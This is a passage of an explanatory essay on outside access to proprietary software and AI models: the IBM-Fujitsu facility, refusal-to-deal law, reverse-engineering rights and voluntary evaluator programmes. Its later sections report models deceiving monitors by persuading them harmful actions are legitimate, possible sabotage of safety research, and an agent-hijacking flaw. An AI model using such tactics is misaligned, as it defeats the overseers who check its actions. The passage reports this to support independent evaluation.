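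Fujitsu paid most, and perhaps all, of the $833.2 million to settle the copyright claims and license existing programs. Stork describes the $237 million balance as an up-front payment for access to the facility, but Tech Monitor lists it as the last installment on the license. Fujitsu paid a separate annual fee for the facility and the accompanying immunity. The first year's fee would be between $25.7 million and $51.3 million, depending on how many IBM programs Fujitsu examined. Because the fee rose with use, Fujitsu had a reason to ask only for what it needed.

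Fujitsu's rights were due to end in stages, which Tech Monitor set out in its report on the facility's approval:

| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| January 1, 1994 | Programs that IBM released from this date on were not available in the facility |
| January 1, 1996 | Fujitsu could no longer request material, and the facility would close |
| June 25, 1997 | Programs that IBM released after this date were not covered at all |
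| January 1, 1999 | Fujitsu lost its remaining access to material on the programs released up to June 1997 |
| November 29, 2002 | The arbitrators' authority over disputes expired |

After the facility closed, Fujitsu would first have to look for what it needed in freely available manuals and object code. If that failed, IBM could either give it the information directly or let it consult particular licensed manuals or source code. For networking and data sharing, Fujitsu could use only programs released before 1994. Later programs were available only for information about running customers' applications.

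### What is known about its use

Fujitsu had the option to use the facility. Arioka writes that it exercised this option until 1993, when it declined, and that observers expected it to keep declining from 1994 on. This suggests that the facility was in active use for about four years.

Arioka attributes the decision to changes in the computer business. Customers were moving from mainframes to personal computers and workstations, and people in the industry concluded that Fujitsu was giving up on IBM compatibility. There is no sign that Fujitsu stopped because the facility had failed. But Fujitsu was the only user and gave up the arrangement after about four years, so there is little evidence of whether the rules would have kept working for a decade.

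Fujitsu kept developing its operating system during those years. It announced a new version, MSP-EX, in June 1989 and added features in September 1990, when it introduced a new group of mainframes, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *【Fujitsu】 OSIV/MSP (MSP-EX)*. The 1989 announcement probably came too soon for the new version to have benefited much from the facility. The 1990 features could have benefited, but the announcement doesn't connect them to information from the survey sheets.

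The most useful evidence would be how many sheets Fujitsu's readers filled in, how many the reviewers rejected, and whether any of IBM's design leaked out, but none of this appears to have become public. The arbitrators kept much of the case confidential and ordered both companies not to comment further on the 1988 ruling, so the lack of public complaints is weak evidence that the rules worked. Fujitsu kept paying for access it could have declined, which is stronger evidence.

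Mnookin has defended the arrangement, but he helped write its rules. Harvard Law School's *Bargain Hunting* credits the facility with keeping IBM's property safe while Fujitsu paid heavily to use selected facts about IBM's programs, which is a fair description of the rules.

### The critics

The final rules let Fujitsu take only certain kinds of information out of the secured facility, from programs already on the market, and the right would expire. This was much narrower than the "unlimited hunting license in IBM's own preserve" that Frederick Withington, a computer consultant, described a few days after the 1987 order, when the arbitrators still had more than a year of work to do on the details. But Fujitsu's staff could read all the source code that IBM delivered, so the limits depended on the reviewers' judgment and on the staff not disclosing what else they had read.

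Other analysts doubted that Fujitsu would learn enough. Stephen Cohen of Soundview Financial Group thought it would be better off with access than without it, but "a long way from having a copy," according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Expected to Get Large Award in Settlement With Fujitsu Today*. The arbitrators intended Fujitsu to have less than a copy, since it was supposed to write its own code. Only Fujitsu's developers could judge whether interface information alone was enough to write a good compatible system.

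Jay Goldberg, who chaired the software trade group Adapso, objected that it was "unthinkable" for Japanese companies to see IBM's source code while American companies could not. Only one Japanese company, Fujitsu, could see it, as the arbitrators did not extend the arrangement to Hitachi. In their newspaper announcement, the arbitrators wrote that they believed their order would promote competition in IBM-compatible operating systems. That answers the complaint that the order was bad for the market, but it doesn't explain why other competitors were left out. They were left out because IBM had made a contract with Fujitsu and not with them.

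Some analysts thought IBM was foolish to give a law professor and a retired railroad executive so much control over its future, with no appeal, when it had an excellent record in court. The Associated Press' *Commercial Cases Increase 84% Since '83* countered that arbitration had probably saved each company tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in legal fees and removed a crippling uncertainty. The arbitrators took 26 months to reach their first ruling, compared with thirteen years for the government's antitrust case.

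People also disagreed about who had won. Tech Monitor called Fujitsu the runaway winner and expected it to compete with IBM's system software around the world. In Time's *Intellectual Property*, an analyst at Bear Stearns called the outcome a "masterstroke by IBM", saying it had got Fujitsu to admit theft. But Fujitsu had admitted nothing in 1983, and the arbitrators had made no finding against it. Tech Monitor's prediction also looks doubtful, because Fujitsu had stopped using the facility by 1993. Fujitsu had won the right to sell compatible software without fear of being sued by IBM, but mainframes were in decline and Siemens had already dropped Fujitsu's operating system.

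Stork doubted that many other companies would arbitrate software copyright disputes this way. Most copyright opponents have no contract with each other, so nothing obliges them to arbitrate. A company with a strong legal case also has little reason to risk a compromise. When Lotus accused a small company, Paperback Software, of copying its spreadsheet program, Paperback's head proposed arbitration, but Lotus did not respond favorably. A lawyer for the chip maker Intel, which was suing the Japanese company NEC over copied chip designs, said his client believed it was entitled to choose its own licensees. If copyright law had been clearer in 1982, IBM might have taken the same position, and Fujitsu would then have had no contract under which to ask for the source code.

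## What current law gives an outsider who is refused

An outsider whom an AI developer refuses today would need to rely on more than CalComp and Memorex. The US Supreme Court has since decided two leading cases on when a monopolist must cooperate with someone it would rather refuse, ruling for a small ski company in 1985 and against a telephone customer in 2004. European courts have developed separate tests, and in 2025 they made some kinds of access easier to claim.

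### Ski tickets and telephone lines

In the 1970s Aspen Skiing Company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. Since 1962 skiers had usually been able to buy a six-day ticket good on every mountain, and the companies generally divided the money according to where people skied. In 1978 Aspen Skiing offered Highlands a fixed 12.5 percent, well below its usual share. One of Aspen Skiing's directors later told a Highlands official that he had wanted an offer Highlands "could not accept".

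Highlands tried to create its own four-mountain ticket. It offered to buy Aspen Skiing's lift tickets at full retail price, but Aspen Skiing refused. Highlands then gave skiers vouchers for the other three mountains, backed by money in a local bank, and Aspen Skiing wouldn't accept them. Highlands' share of the Aspen market fell from 20.5 percent to 11 percent in four years. A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, which the trial judge tripled.

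The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Aspen Skiing had ended an arrangement that was popular with skiers and had begun when three independent companies were competing. It had also turned away paying customers without a normal business reason. The jury could infer that the company was giving up short-run sales to weaken its rival in the long run.

One of Aspen Skiing's excuses was that nobody could count the skiers reliably. Highlands had offered to pay a national accounting firm to do it, but Aspen Skiing objected that it would have no way to "control" the audit. The Supreme Court mentioned this exchange in explaining why the jury could disbelieve the company. The refusal was only evidence of motive in a case about lift tickets, and the Court did not recognize a right to an audit. But if an AI developer gave the same reason for excluding an evaluator, the evaluator's lawyers could use it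 as evidence of the developer's motive.

The U.S. Supreme Court drew the limits much more tightly in *Verizon Communications, Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 federal law required Verizon to share its local telephone network with competitors. A New York law firm that bought its service from one of them, AT&T, sued Verizon, alleging that it handled competitors' orders badly to keep customers. The Court rejected the claim and described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Aspen Skiing's change of mind had suggested that it was sacrificing profit to hurt a rival. Verizon's reluctance did not suggest this, because Verizon had never chosen to deal with these competitors.

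In his *Trinko* opinion, Justice Scalia stressed that antitrust law puts no general duty to deal on companies, even monopolists, according to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Trinko Decision*. He worried that forced sharing would discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing, and would require judges to set prices and terms, which they do poorly.

It also matters whether the company already sells what the outsider wants. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled against Otter Tail, a power company that refused to sell wholesale electricity to towns that wanted to run their own systems. The Justice Department, in its chapter on refusals to deal, notes the finding that "no engineering factors" prevented the sales. Otter Tail and Aspen Skiing refused to sell certain buyers something they already sold to others, while Verizon would have had to build new systems to provide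 something it had never offered the public. AI developers already sell ordinary paid accounts, as Aspen Skiing sold lift tickets, but most frontier developers don't sell access to their models' weights.

In Trinko, Verizon had a duty to share its network under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, but the justices held that breaching that duty was not automatically an antitrust violation. They thought antitrust law had less to add where a regulator was already supervising the company. A law giving outside evaluators access to AI models would therefore need its own means of enforcement.

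### Access as a remedy for something else

US courts are more willing to order access after a company has broken antitrust law in some other way. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, largely by restricting how computer makers and others could promote rival browsers. The court did not hold that Microsoft had broken the law by keeping its interfaces secret. But Microsoft's later settlement with the Justice Department, which a judge approved in 2002, required it to publish the interfaces its own add-on programs used to call on Windows, and to license the protocols Windows used to communicate with Microsoft's servers.

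The settlement's security exception let Microsoft withhold only those details that would compromise systems such as encryption, authentication and virus protection. Microsoft still had to disclose the rest.

Microsoft also had to pay for a technical committee of three outside software experts, who could read its source code and question its staff. Nobody who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year could serve. This is probably the closest US antitrust law has come to giving an independent auditor white-box access. But the experts were checking whether Microsoft obeyed the settlement, and had no mandate to judge whether Windows was safe. They could not speak publicly about their work, and nobody could use their findings as evidence in court. An evaluator who wanted to warn the public would find those terms unacceptable.

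The Microsoft settlement was supposed to last five years, but parts of it lasted until 2011, mainly because the company took so long to produce usable documentation of its protocols.

Google's search case is following a similar course. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, chiefly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He did order it to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results, so that Google would not keep the benefits of its illegal conduct. The judgment runs for six years and provides for a technical committee, as PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies* explains.

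Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026), and asked to pause the data sharing. Google argues in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that sharing would put Americans' privacy at risk and discourage competitors from building their own products. Scalia made much the same point about competitors in *Trinko*.

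Mehta denied the pause for now in May 2026. He agreed with the government that sharing was months away and that Google could not yet show irreparable harm, MLex (2026) reported. The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again. Later that month Google filed its brief in the appeals court, while the Justice Department was cross-appealing for stronger remedies, including a sale of Chrome, according to AlgeriaTech (2026). The parties were also disputing how Google's right to object fitted with the technical committee's role. Nearly two years after the ruling on liability, no competitor had received data under the order.

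These cases are of limited help to an AI evaluator. In both, the government had to win a long lawsuit about something else, and it then sought access for the defendant's competitors. An evaluator could benefit if the government asked for a technical committee with a wider mandate, but the evaluator could not start that process itself.

### The European tests

European courts have accepted since the 1970s that a dominant company's refusal can itself be an abuse. They have changed the conditions several times:

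| Case | What the company refused | When a refusal is an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Magill (1995) | Television listings for a weekly guide | The listings are indispensable, the refusal blocks a new product that consumers want and reserves a second market for the owner, and nothing justifies it |
| Bronner (1998) | Use of a newspaper home-delivery network | The service is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, and nothing justifies it |
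| IMS Health (2004) | A copyrighted system of sales areas for reporting drug sales | The system is indispensable, and the refusal blocks a new product, excludes all competition in a second market and has no justification |
| Microsoft (2007) | Information for connecting rival servers to Windows | The information is indispensable, the refusal risks eliminating effective competition and limits technical development at consumers' expense, and nothing justifies it |
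| Android Auto (2025) | Making an app work on car screens | The owner built the platform for outsiders to use, access would make the app more attractive, the refusal can harm competition, and nothing justifies it |

In Magill, Irish and British broadcasters each published a guide to their own programs and would not let an independent publisher put all the listings in one magazine. They lost because viewers wanted a combined guide and nobody offered one. But in Bronner, a small Austrian newspaper could not force a larger publisher to share its delivery network. The network was not indispensable, because the newspaper could sell papers through shops or by mail.

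The court that decided the Microsoft case in 2007 relaxed two of these conditions. The European Commission did not have to identify a particular new product that Microsoft's refusal had blocked, or wait until every competitor had left the market. The court also rejected Microsoft's argument that protecting its intellectual property and its incentive to innovate justified the refusal.

The court did annul the part of the Commission's decision that ordered Microsoft to accept and pay for an independent monitoring trustee with access to its staff, documents and source code. It held that the Commission had no legal power to hand its investigative powers to an outsider or to make Microsoft pay for the trustee. Microsoft had agreed to a similar arrangement in the United States five years earlier. Without such consent, a regulator that wants to send in outside experts, such as AI auditors, needs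 a statute that allows it.

The legal test that helps outsiders most came from a dispute over Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused, saying at first that only media and messaging apps were compatible because it had no template for others. Later it cited security and the need to ration its engineers' time. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

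The Court of Justice of the EU's *A refusal by an undertaking in a dominant position* (2025) explains that Enel did not have to show that Android Auto was indispensable. Bronner requires that showing when a company built something for its own business. Google had built Android Auto for other companies to use too, so forcing it to admit one more did less damage to its property rights and its incentive to invest. It also didn't matter that JuicePass and its competitors had kept growing without access, if the refusal could still hinder competition.

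When no template exists, Google may refuse if creating one would compromise the platform's security or integrity or be technically impossible. Otherwise it must develop the template within a reasonable time, for appropriate payment. A shortage of engineers is not one of these grounds for refusal, though the cost of the work counts toward the price. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) points out that a dominant platform may therefore have to create interoperability information that does not yet exist, whereas IBM's 1956 decree only required it to hand over documents it already had.

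Ashurst's *Does the Essential Facilities Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?* stresses that a competition authority must still prove that the refusal can harm competition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty*, adopted in September 2026, keep the distinction between private and shared facilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies*, the strict test applies to inputs that a company developed solely for its own use, and the Commission will assess other restrictions on access more broadly. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* notes that the guidelines bind only the Commission, though national courts may follow them.

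### Studying software one already has

IBM recently fought a case in England over how far a customer may study software it has licensed. LzLabs, a Swiss company, developed a product that let customers run their IBM mainframe programs on ordinary servers. LzLabs needed to know how IBM's software behaved, so in 2013 its British subsidiary, Winsopia, bought an IBM mainframe and licensed the software.

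Winsopia ran tests and LzLabs wrote the new product. An LzLabs developer who wanted to know something submitted a written request, which a review team checked. Winsopia then ran the test and removed IBM's material from the results, and the review team checked what remained. Under the original rules, Winsopia's staff and LzLabs' developers were not allowed to telephone each other or knowingly be in the same building.

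This resembled Fujitsu's secured facility but had no neutral administrator, because LzLabs owned the company that did the filtering. In March 2014 John Moores, who financed the project, complained that the separation was a waste of time and money, and the companies relaxed the rules the following month.

IBM's license prohibited reverse engineering except where the law permitted it and did not let a contract take the right away. British law, which follows the EU's Software Directive, protects two such rights. The High Court's *IBM United Kingdom Limited v LzLabs GmbH & Ors* (2025) sets them out:

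- **Observing, studying and testing.** A lawful user may do this to work out the ideas behind a program, while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing it as the license allows.
- **Decompiling.** A lawful user may turn the program's code back into a more readable form, but only when this is necessary to make an independent program work with it or with another program. The user may not use the information for anything else.

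A contract term that prohibits either of these is void. In an earlier case about the right to observe, World Programming had used a learning edition of SAS Institute's statistical software to build a competing product, although the license restricted how the edition could be used. The EU's highest court ruled in 2012 that a licensee could study the program without the owner's permission while doing things the license allowed. The English judge in that case had read the right as depending on what users did with the program, not why they did it. On that reading, a software company could not let customers run a program and then forbid them to learn from how it behaved.

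IBM argued that the right to observe covered only black-box testing. The defendants argued that it extended to the interfaces that customers' programs relied on, even where finding them meant examining code. Mrs Justice O'Farrell asked in each instance whether the defendants had studied the ideas behind IBM's program or the way IBM had expressed them in code, rather than whether something was an interface.

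The first alleged breach shows what O'Farrell did not accept as observation or testing. In 2014 a Winsopia engineer noticed that a customer's program was using an unusual amount of processing power. He traced this to an IBM component, translated part of its machine code into readable instructions, and wrote up 35 of them in an email that soon reached LzLabs and Moores. O'Farrell said he could have studied how the component functioned by running the customer's program and examining its input and output. But he had gone further and analyzed each instruction to find out how IBM's code produced the result. She held that this was neither observation nor testing, and that it broke the license.

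O'Farrell ruled for IBM on most of the alleged breaches and held LzLabs, Winsopia and Moores liable. She also decided that IBM had validly ended the license. Winsopia had refused to let IBM audit its use of the software, although the license gave IBM that right and allowed it to use an independent auditor. Under the license, only IBM, the dominant company, had a right to inspect the other party.

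In July 2025 the Court of Appeal refused the defendants permission to appeal in *LZLabs Gmbh & Ors v IBM UK Limited* (2025). They had raised 35 grounds containing more than 150 complaints. Lord Justice Coulson thought it clear that observing, testing and studying a program was "entirely different" from reverse engineering it. He said the case depended on its own facts and had no wider public significance, which limits its value as a precedent.

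O'Farrell barred LzLabs from marketing the product and ordered the defendants to surrender or destroy IBM's programs under an independent forensic firm's supervision. They also had to pay £20 million toward IBM's legal costs, with damages still to come, according to Jones Day's *UK Court Rules on Reverse Engineering of Mainframe Software* (2025). By October LzLabs was in insolvency proceedings in Switzerland and had asked a US bankruptcy court to halt IBM's US patent suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Swiss Tech Company Seeks US Bankruptcy Protection Against IBM* (2025).

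The right to observe could help an AI tester in Britain or the EU whose contract allows ordinary use of a model but prohibits safety testing. It applies most clearly when the tester has a copy of the model. The British statute protects a lawful user of "a copy of a computer program", and someone who sends questions to a model on the developer's servers may not have one. Courts would also have to decide whether a model's weights are a computer program. The right to decompile helps even less, because a safety evaluator isn't trying to build a compatible product. Neither right clearly stops a developer from closing the tester's account, after which the tester is no longer a lawful user.

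### What testers risk in the United States

American law has no equivalent of the European rule that voids such contract terms. In 2003 a federal appeals court enforced a license that prohibited reverse engineering, even though copyright law might otherwise have allowed it. A developer can therefore ban testing in its terms of use and sue a tester who breaks the ban. But the developer would have to prove a loss to recover much money, so closing the tester's account is usually more practical.

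The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is more frightening because it carries criminal penalties. It became less of a threat to testers in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled for a police officer who had taken money to search a license-plate database. He was entitled to use the database, and his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the Act. By the same reasoning, a tester with a valid account probably doesn't commit a crime just by asking questions the terms prohibit.

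The risk rises once the developer has closed the account. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. An evaluator who opened a new account under another name after a clear warning could be in a similar position. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a developer from suing, and a test for bias or dangerous advice may not count as security research.

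Another federal law prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and in 2024 researchers asked for one to cover testing generative AI for bias and other harmful outputs. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian agreed. The Office thought the researchers' problem came mostly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

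In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed dealing with that control by asking developers to make two promises, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would not sue people who did good-faith research in the public interest and followed established practices for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not close their accounts for that research.

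The legal promise is fairly easy for a developer to make, since suing a well-meaning researcher would be embarrassing anyway. The technical promise is harder, because someone testing whether a model will help make a weapon sends much the same messages as someone who wants the weapon, and the developer needs a way to tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted outside organizations could vet researchers. They considered companies' own researcher access programs a poor substitute, partly because the company chooses who gets in.

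Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers, and that companies sometimes suspended those who reported flaws. Its proposal relied on voluntary commitments, so a tester has nothing to enforce against a developer that has not made them. The failed copyright exemption would not have filled this gap, because developers could still have closed testers' accounts.

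### A nonprofit evaluator sues

Suppose a nonprofit has tested a frontier developer's model for two years, paying the normal prices and publishing its findings. After the nonprofit reports that the model gives dangerous medical advice, the developer closes the nonprofit's account for violating the terms of use. The nonprofit sues for monopolization under section 2 of the Sherman Act.

The nonprofit would first have to show that the developer has monopoly power. Judges define a market by what buyers in general could switch to, and most customers can choose among several developers. The nonprofit could argue that the market consists of access to this one model, because testing another company's model won't reveal whether this one is dangerous. But Telex shows how easily a plaintiff can lose with a market drawn around one company's product.

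The nonprofit's history as a customer is the best part of its case. The developer dealt with it voluntarily for two years, at the developer's own prices, and still sells the same access to everyone else. In this respect the nonprofit resembles Highlands asking to buy lift tickets. The developer is also giving up revenue by closing the account. But in Aspen the lost revenue mattered because the company seemed to expect a reward later, when its rival was weaker. The nonprofit is not the developer's rival, and the developer may only want to avoid bad publicity, which isn't monopolization. The developer would also say that it closes every account that tries to get around its safeguards.

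The nonprofit would have more trouble showing harm to competition. It could argue that customers choose better when outsiders publish test results, and that a developer that suppresses those results escapes pressure to improve. This is a reasonable economic argument, but it would need evidence that test results had changed customers' choices, or would have. The argument would be stronger if several developers had agreed to shut out evaluators. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld an order against Indiana dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from patients' insurers, because the agreement deprived customers of information they wanted.

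The nonprofit would also need standing, the right to bring the suit. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decides Major Monopolization Case* explains that Justice Stevens would have dismissed Trinko because the law firm's injury derived from harm to AT&T. The nonprofit's position is a little better because it is a direct customer. But a plaintiff's loss has to result from reduced competition, and the nonprofit would have lost the ability to do research even if the developer had faced many competitors.

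If the nonprofit somehow won, a judge could order the developer to reopen the account at its published prices, without having to invent any terms. The judge in Aspen did something similar by ordering the companies to offer a ticket modeled on one that Aspen Skiing already accepted at another resort. The nonprofit would regain its black-box access but would have no claim to the weights or to unreleased models.

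In the EU the nonprofit could complain to the Commission or a national authority, or sue in a national court. It would still have to show that the developer was dominant, and so would have the same difficulty defining the market. If it succeeded, it could cite Android Auto to argue that it need not prove access indispensable, because a developer that sells access so that other companies can build products on its model has created something for outsiders to use. The developer would find it hard to justify the refusal on security grounds if it let other customers send similar questions. But the nonprofit would still need to show that closing its account could harm competition in some market. If it gives its reports away and competes with nobody, it would probably fail to show this.

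### A commercial evaluator sues

Now suppose the evaluator is a company that tests AI models for banks and hospitals before they buy them. The developer starts selling its own testing service and closes the evaluator's account a month later. The evaluator offers to pay full price, and the developer refuses.

This is much closer to Aspen. The developer used to supply this competitor and now turns away its money, while still offering the same terms to others. Highlands had also been willing to pay retail price, and an Aspen Skiing official told it, "we will not support our competition." A similar email from the developer would be valuable evidence, as would proof that the developer's own testers send the kinds of questions that led it to close the evaluator's account.

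A more promising option for the evaluator is to define the market as the testing of this developer's model. In 1992 the Supreme Court let independent repair companies go to trial against Kodak, which had stopped selling them parts for its photocopiers. Kodak argued that it couldn't have monopoly power over repairs because it faced plenty of competition in selling the machines. The Court replied that owners who had already bought a Kodak machine might be locked in. The same could be true of a hospital that had built its systems around one model, though not of one still choosing a model. The developer would argue that most customers can switch models far more cheaply than they could replace a photocopier.

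Harm to competition is easier to show, and so is standing. The evaluator's customers lose a choice of testers and may pay more for a worse service, and the evaluator loses business because a competitor has excluded it. A judge could again order the developer to reopen the account. The developer would still have a serious defense if it could show that it had a real security reason and applied it to everyone. A court that gave Trinko real weight might also be reluctant to extend Aspen at all.

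US antitrust law therefore offers more to an evaluator with a commercial stake than to one without. A developer that sells no testing service also faces less legal risk if it shuts evaluators out. A developer that does sell one could respond to a lawsuit by closing it, which would make it harder for the evaluator to explain what the refusal was meant to achieve.

In the EU, the commercial evaluator would have a fairly strong case if it could prove dominance. A refusal can be abusive even while the company that wants access continues to grow. The evaluator might also ask for more than its old account, since ordinary accounts often have filters that block the questions a tester needs to ask. It could request a special testing interface, much as Enel wanted a template for charging apps. The developer would have to build one unless this was technically impossible or would compromise the security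 or integrity of its system. An interface without filters could be dangerous if misused. The evaluator would argue that the developer could restrict it to vetted testers, and the case might depend on whether that was safe enough.

A request for the weights would probably fall under the older, stricter cases, because the developer created them for its own use and doesn't share them. The evaluator's best argument would come from Magill, because customers may want an independent report on a model and the developer cannot supply one, just as no broadcaster published a guide to everyone's programs. But the evaluator would also have to prove that it could not do the work without the weights. If other companies were already selling useful tests with only black-box access, the evaluator would have the same problem as the Austrian newspaper that could sell its papers in shops.

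## Testing by agreement: what developers now let outsiders see

An evaluator who would probably lose in court can still ask for access, and as of late 2026 the leading developers often agree. They have let outsiders test models before release and read internal risk assessments, and Anthropic has given one team space in its offices. These arrangements are voluntary, and the developer picks the outsider, decides what to show, and usually keeps some control over what the outsider publishes.

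### Who tests, and on what terms

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before their developers release them and publishes some of its findings, as in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements give it access to major new models before and after release.

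In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who exploited them could have taken over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Such a finding demands little of the developer and may prevent much bigger problems, which helps explain why companies sign these agreements.

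METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published some of the most detailed reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its own assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies might start operating outside the companies' control. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem.

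Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports followed. The terms varied a good deal:

| Review | What the evaluator saw | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot, spring 2026 | Internal models, their chain of thought and non-public evidence | Could withhold non-public evidence, but had no editorial control |
| SecureBio on chemical and biological weapons, July 2026 | Anthropic's unredacted report, 110 more pages and answers to over 70 questions | Could veto or redact |
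| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR on AI research, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted a lot |

The details about SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, come from Akinai (春夏冬) (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, a Japanese news report on Anthropic's evaluators.

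In October, Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. According to Akinai, six METR staff members received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic excludes a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged communications and the architecture of its models. It also keeps the six separate from the rest of METR to stop its information from spreading.

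Anthropic now sorts evaluators into three tiers. An evaluator at the lowest tier conducts a narrow investigation using material Anthropic chooses, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An evaluator at the middle tier sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still demand deletions in categories fixed in advance, but the evaluator may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. METR's embedded team is at the top tier, with the same publication rights and much wider access. Anthropic has the final say on whether information falls into one of the categories, so the public depends on METR to reveal that something important is missing.

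Other developers may follow. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company would match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators.

Most of these reviews don't happen just before a release. In a June 2026 progress report, METR favored periodic assessments of a whole company over checks on single models as they come out. Developers use new models internally before selling them, so a check timed to the release comes too late for some of the risk. A periodic review also avoids the pressure of a launch date. But because no launch depends on its result, the company can carry on after a bad one unless it has promised otherwise.

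### METR's October review

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 15, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument as numbered claims. Anthropic thought its models were unlikely to be very good at causing harm without being noticed. It expected little harm from the misalignment it already knew about. It thought it very unlikely that a model had severe hidden misalignment that affected its behavior across contexts, and it expected little harm from hidden misalignment that appeared only in particular contexts. It also thought its safeguards would probably limit the damage if some of these claims were wrong.

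METR published its assessment on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new access terms, so they did not have unrestricted access to its systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. After comments from Anthropic, METR clarified some wording and improved the method of an experiment, but did not change its conclusions.

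METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because its main reason will weaken as models keep getting more capable.

The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Akinai describes two of their objections. First, Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could get past the company's internal monitoring. METR thought this was a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, because the benchmark missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had since used such tactics in real incidents. Second, some incidents fitted the description of the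 hidden, context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic had expected to cause little harm, and METR thought this cast doubt on the whole line of argument.

The public version of the report left out examples of worrying behavior by models and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR's reviewers thought that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier than the public evidence suggested, and that the monitoring was weaker. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the redacted items. They also recommended attacking the monitoring system from end to end to find its gaps, and adding to Anthropic's list of dangers the possibility that an AI might corrupt the company's internal decisions about safety.

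Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too reassured, and METR could warn the public about this because it had read the private one. But METR was still relying on a document written by Anthropic, so it could find weak arguments and evidence that did not fit, but had little way to discover anything Anthropic had left out of both versions.

The veto also matters, even though Anthropic did not use it, because if a company can block reviews, the public may see only the ones the company accepts. METR's statement that Anthropic had cut nothing settles the question for this review, but it doesn't show whether a company has stopped some other review. Anthropic has given up its veto over the embedded team's reports, which is an improvement.

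### What each kind of access can establish

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues made the standard case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs can readily show that a model is able to do something. Getting usable instructions for making a weapon, for example, proves that the model's safeguards can fail. But a thousand refusals don't prove that no other wording would work, and the tester must search for one that does largely by trial and error.

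White-box access helps a tester find problems in a model. The tester can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model toward a forbidden answer, and look for internal activity associated with deception or a particular piece of knowledge. The tester can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether it has abilities it did not show in ordinary tests. The tester may still miss problems, but a more thorough search makes a clean result stronger evidence that there are none.

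Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as training methods, data, internal test results and deployment plans. Auditors need this information to check claims about the developer's conduct. For example, they can't tell from a model's weights whether anyone reads the alerts from the developer's monitoring system.

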